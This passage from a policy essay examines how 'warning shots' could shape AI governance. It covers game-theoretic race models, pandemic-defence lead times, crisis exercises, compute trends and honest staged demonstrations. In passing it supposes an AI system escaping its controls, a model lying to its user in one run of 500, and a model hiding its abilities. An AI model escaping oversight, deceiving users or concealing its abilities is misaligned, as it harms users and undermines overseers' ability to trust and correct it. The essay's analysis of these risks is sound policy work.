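In a hypothetical example, V is 20, I is 8, π is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing. At first both countries think each would lose 100 in a disaster. Then a warning convinces them that each would lose 200.

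| What happens | Country's payoff if D is 100 | Country's payoff if D is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 | 16 − 40 − 8 = −32 |
| Its rival deploys first | −20 | −40 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Leading beats following by 8 both before and after the warning, but the suicide region has grown from values of V between 10 and 35 to values between 10 and 60.

A warning can even speed up the race if each country thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose a country thinks its own AI has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's has a 0.75 chance. When D is 100, it will want to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 3.75, instead of 10. When D is 200, it will want to deploy first even if AGI is worth nothing, to stop the rival from doing so.

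Tan concludes that a warning shot will not change the race on its own. This follows from the formulas if a warning changes only D, but a demonstration that an AI system had escaped its controls would more naturally change π, the chance of safety. A change in π does not cancel out, because a country gains no prize from an unsafe AGI. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.3 in the example, leading would be worth 2 less than following, and neither country would want to go first. A drop of that size would deter them only if the prize, V, were modest. If V were 1,000, π would have to fall below 0.008 before either country held back.

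The last row of the table bears on a more important assumption. Tan's central comparison is between leading and following, which assumes that somebody will deploy. If each country could verify that the other was holding back, it would compare leading with a payoff of zero. Deploying would then leave it 12 worse off before the warning and 32 worse off after it, so both countries would have good reason to wait. The size of the disaster would matter again, because joint restraint removes the harm, while restraint by one country leaves the rival to cause it. The warning would also make joint restraint more stable, because it would raise the level V must pass before deploying looked worthwhile from 35 to 60.

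Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would let both countries put safety first while neither was close to deploying. But a country that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system. Tan proposes sharing the prize and making the leader post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. In the numerical example, the follower would need about 42% of the prize, or the leader would have to post 200, twice the cost of the disaster to one country. Tan admits that no country or company could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller deposits would still help.

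*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes joint restraint as a possibility from the start. Each country chooses to proceed cautiously or hurry, and both lose *c* if either hurries. The winner gets *A*, the loser gets *B*, and a cautious country has a chance *x* of beating a hurried one. Before subtracting *c*, hurrying against a cautious rival raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), so it is worthwhile only if that amount exceeds *c*.

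Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so hurrying gains 24. If c is 10, both countries will hurry, even though both would do better if neither did. If a warning persuades them that c is 30, mutual caution becomes stable, because a country that hurried alone would get 54 instead of 60. But mutual hurrying also remains stable, because a country that slowed down alone would get 6 instead of the 30 it would get if it kept hurrying. The warning makes cooperation possible, but each country still needs a way to check what the other is doing.

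*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar result. It calculates that if losing control of AI is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable when countries believe the chance of losing control is at least 10%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the race a "trust dilemma". Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation as they accumulate.

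These models show what follows from their assumptions, but they don't measure what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, which suggests that a demonstration would help if it created that shared view. A secret briefing that frightened only one government would not do so, and it might well make the race worse if it also revealed how powerful the technology was. A demonstration that experts from both countries could examine together would have a better chance.

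### Patches take weeks and vaccines take years

Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, as some did after Mythos. Some digital defences take longer, such as replacing old encryption.

Biological defences take even longer to put in place. Developers have to design a vaccine, test it on people and manufacture it, and then clinics have to inject it. Even the COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year, and the cell-based flu vaccines that President Bush wanted in 2005 took until 2012. Suppose a company found that its newest model could help someone make a pandemic virus, and that anyone could download an equally capable model a year later. If work on a defence began with that discovery and took seven years, it would finish six years after the download became available.

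Leicht and Phillips-Robins want governments to start now on defences against pathogens, including stockpiles of protective equipment, surveillance for new pathogens, and synthesis screening, which means checking custom DNA orders for dangerous sequences. They doubt that society can ever be perfectly protected. They also point out that users can remove the safeguards from an open-source model, and that nobody can recall one after its release. Holding back a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, therefore delays the risk only until someone openly releases an equally capable one.

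*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends working out what governments would need to be able to do in many different AI crises, instead of trying to predict one, because nobody knows which danger will come first. Stores of masks, for example, would be useful whether a virus came from bats or was made in a laboratory with the help of AI.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose preparing a much bigger remedy in advance. Their "Off Switch" consists of the laws, institutions and monitoring of computer chips that would let governments halt dangerous AI development together. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction on its present course. People who think a halt is unnecessary could still support building the Off Switch as a precaution. But a system able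 to stop AI development worldwide would be powerful, and those who controlled it might misuse it.

A remedy also needs someone to carry it out. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes crisis exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, groups of fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of dealing with it. They also had no independent way to test the model and had to rely on its developer's account. Their government had funded that developer in the scenario, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake.

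Then the organisers introduced a second, equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safety constraints. Any influence the officials had over the first developer was no use against this model.

China has a general framework for assigning this kind of responsibility. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into preparation, early warning, rescue and recovery. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for "early risk warning and emergency response" for AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Officials could add a plan for AI to this framework, though having the framework does not mean that anyone has a good plan.

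### When the response goes too far

A government that has not prepared may respond to a warning with the only power it has, often a ban. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear this nearly as much as inaction, and the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI gave them an example. They argue that if civilian agencies lack expertise, the decision will fall to intelligence agencies and the military, which tend towards secrecy and central control. Those agencies could easily persuade a president that the only safe course is to ban open-source models.

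They also worry about "governance by streetlight", in which officials restrict what they happen to notice while developers conceal other things. When the rules are vague, a company's permission to release its model may depend on how well it gets along with the White House.

David Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen go further and dismiss most of these dangers as hypothetical. Leicht and Phillips-Robins grant that restraint is sometimes the best response to a new technology. But even Sacks conceded that the hacking risks from Mythos were "more on the real side", and if opponents of regulation don't prepare a narrow response, they may end up with a broad one.

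Rules can also benefit the companies that are already ahead. The largest developers could easily afford a $50 million licence, but a new one could not, and a ban on open-source models would remove some of their cheapest competition. A leading company that says AI has become too dangerous for just anyone to build may be right and still stand to profit from restrictions. Officials can test a proposed rule for this bias by asking whether it would apply to models that the company uses internally but has not released. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think some of the most serious risks may come from those models, which a rule covering only public releases would miss.

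### Acting before the signal is clear

NASA set up its asteroid office four years after the comet's impacts, and a similar delay might be too long for AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, so that each generation sped up the next. Governments would have much less time to adapt, so the paper recommends writing emergency plans beforehand and using AI to help officials work faster.

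*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI without noticing. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but the finished model can run on a few. Its files could fit on a single large disk, and no government knows how to prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Restraint is therefore far easier before someone trains a dangerous model than afterwards.

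Even limits on training would weaken over time, because better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of this reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, training it in two years would take about 11,000 at the slow rate and 28 at the fast one. Regulators could probably find 11,000 chips, but 28 would be much easier to hide.

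Barnett wants governments to act now by tracking chips, keeping chip production in few hands, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and talking to China. He thinks the burden of these steps is small compared with losing the option to restrain AI. One drawback is that his suggestion to limit small buyers' chip purchases and have them rent computing power instead would benefit the large companies that rent it out.

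People who want to plan for the next warning and people who think waiting for one is a mistake agree on more than their tone suggests. *Preparing for a warning shot* does not recommend waiting, and Elmore objects to relying on disasters to persuade people. They disagree about how planning affects everyone else. A politician who hears that a warning is probably coming has a respectable excuse to do nothing until it arrives. But a movement that demands the strongest measures now, and fails, may have no modest proposal ready when there is a chance to pass one.

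A fast response may also be short-lived. The June export controls came quickly and lasted a few weeks, while a statute is slower to pass and harder to undo. An *if-then commitment* is meant to be both fast and durable. A developer promises in advance to add certain safeguards if its model reaches a certain level of ability. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives a good reason to decide early: people choose more honestly before they know whom the choice will hurt.

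Most of these commitments are voluntary, so a company can weaken one just as it begins to matter. Vague triggers make this easier. Amodei once said that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", which left open what evidence would be strong enough. A law could specify the test, the score and the official who has to act on it. Legislators might choose the wrong score, but they could at least debate it before anyone was frightened.

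### Staged demonstrations and repeated alarms

People who are tired of waiting for a warning may want to stage one. A staged demonstration can be honest, as a fire drill is. Elmore thinks a warning has to jolt people, and says in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that they were jolted when they first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, a demonstration that hurt nobody.

Organisers must first say which parts of a demonstration are staged. The officials in the European exercises knew that FlowGPT was invented, so the exercises could expose gaps in their plans without deceiving anyone about AI. But the exercises were not evidence that a real model could do what FlowGPT did. Such evidence requires testing a real model and admitting the limits of the test. In Dublin, for example, Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute acknowledged that the institute's simulated targets may lack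 some of the defences of real ones.

Organisers should also report how many attempts they made. If a model lies to its user in one run out of 500, a film of that run alone misrepresents its usual behaviour. The true rate may be alarming enough, since a million such runs would produce about 2,000 lies. It also helps if the testers write down beforehand which result would reassure them. Otherwise they may treat even a failed attack as evidence that the model is hiding its abilities, and no result could reassure them.

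*Preparing for a warning shot* mentions complaints that some reported signs of AI misbehaviour were exaggerated, and suggests that researchers who think the danger is enormous may stress ambiguous evidence to encourage caution. They may be sincere, but a listener who catches them doing this once will discount their next result, even if it is sound.

The best protection is to let doubters repeat the demonstration. Where publishing the method would be reckless, the next best is for independent experts to repeat the test in private and publish their verdict. These experts should not depend on the developer for their jobs, and ideally some should have expressed doubts publicly beforehand.

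Repeated warnings lose credibility when most prove false. If a company describes ten models in a row as dangerous and only one proves to be, a sensible listener will give the eleventh warning about a 10% chance of being right. That could still justify an easy precaution, such as checking for software updates, but hardly a burdensome one. People also tire of ambiguous events, and Elmore expects that after a case in which AI might have caused deaths, audiences will worry less about the next one because they have heard it all before.

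False alarms do less damage when the warning gives a probability and people know in advance what will happen at each level, as with the asteroid 2024 YR4. An AI developer could similarly announce the test score at which it will alert the government, and publish all its models' scores, including those below that threshold.
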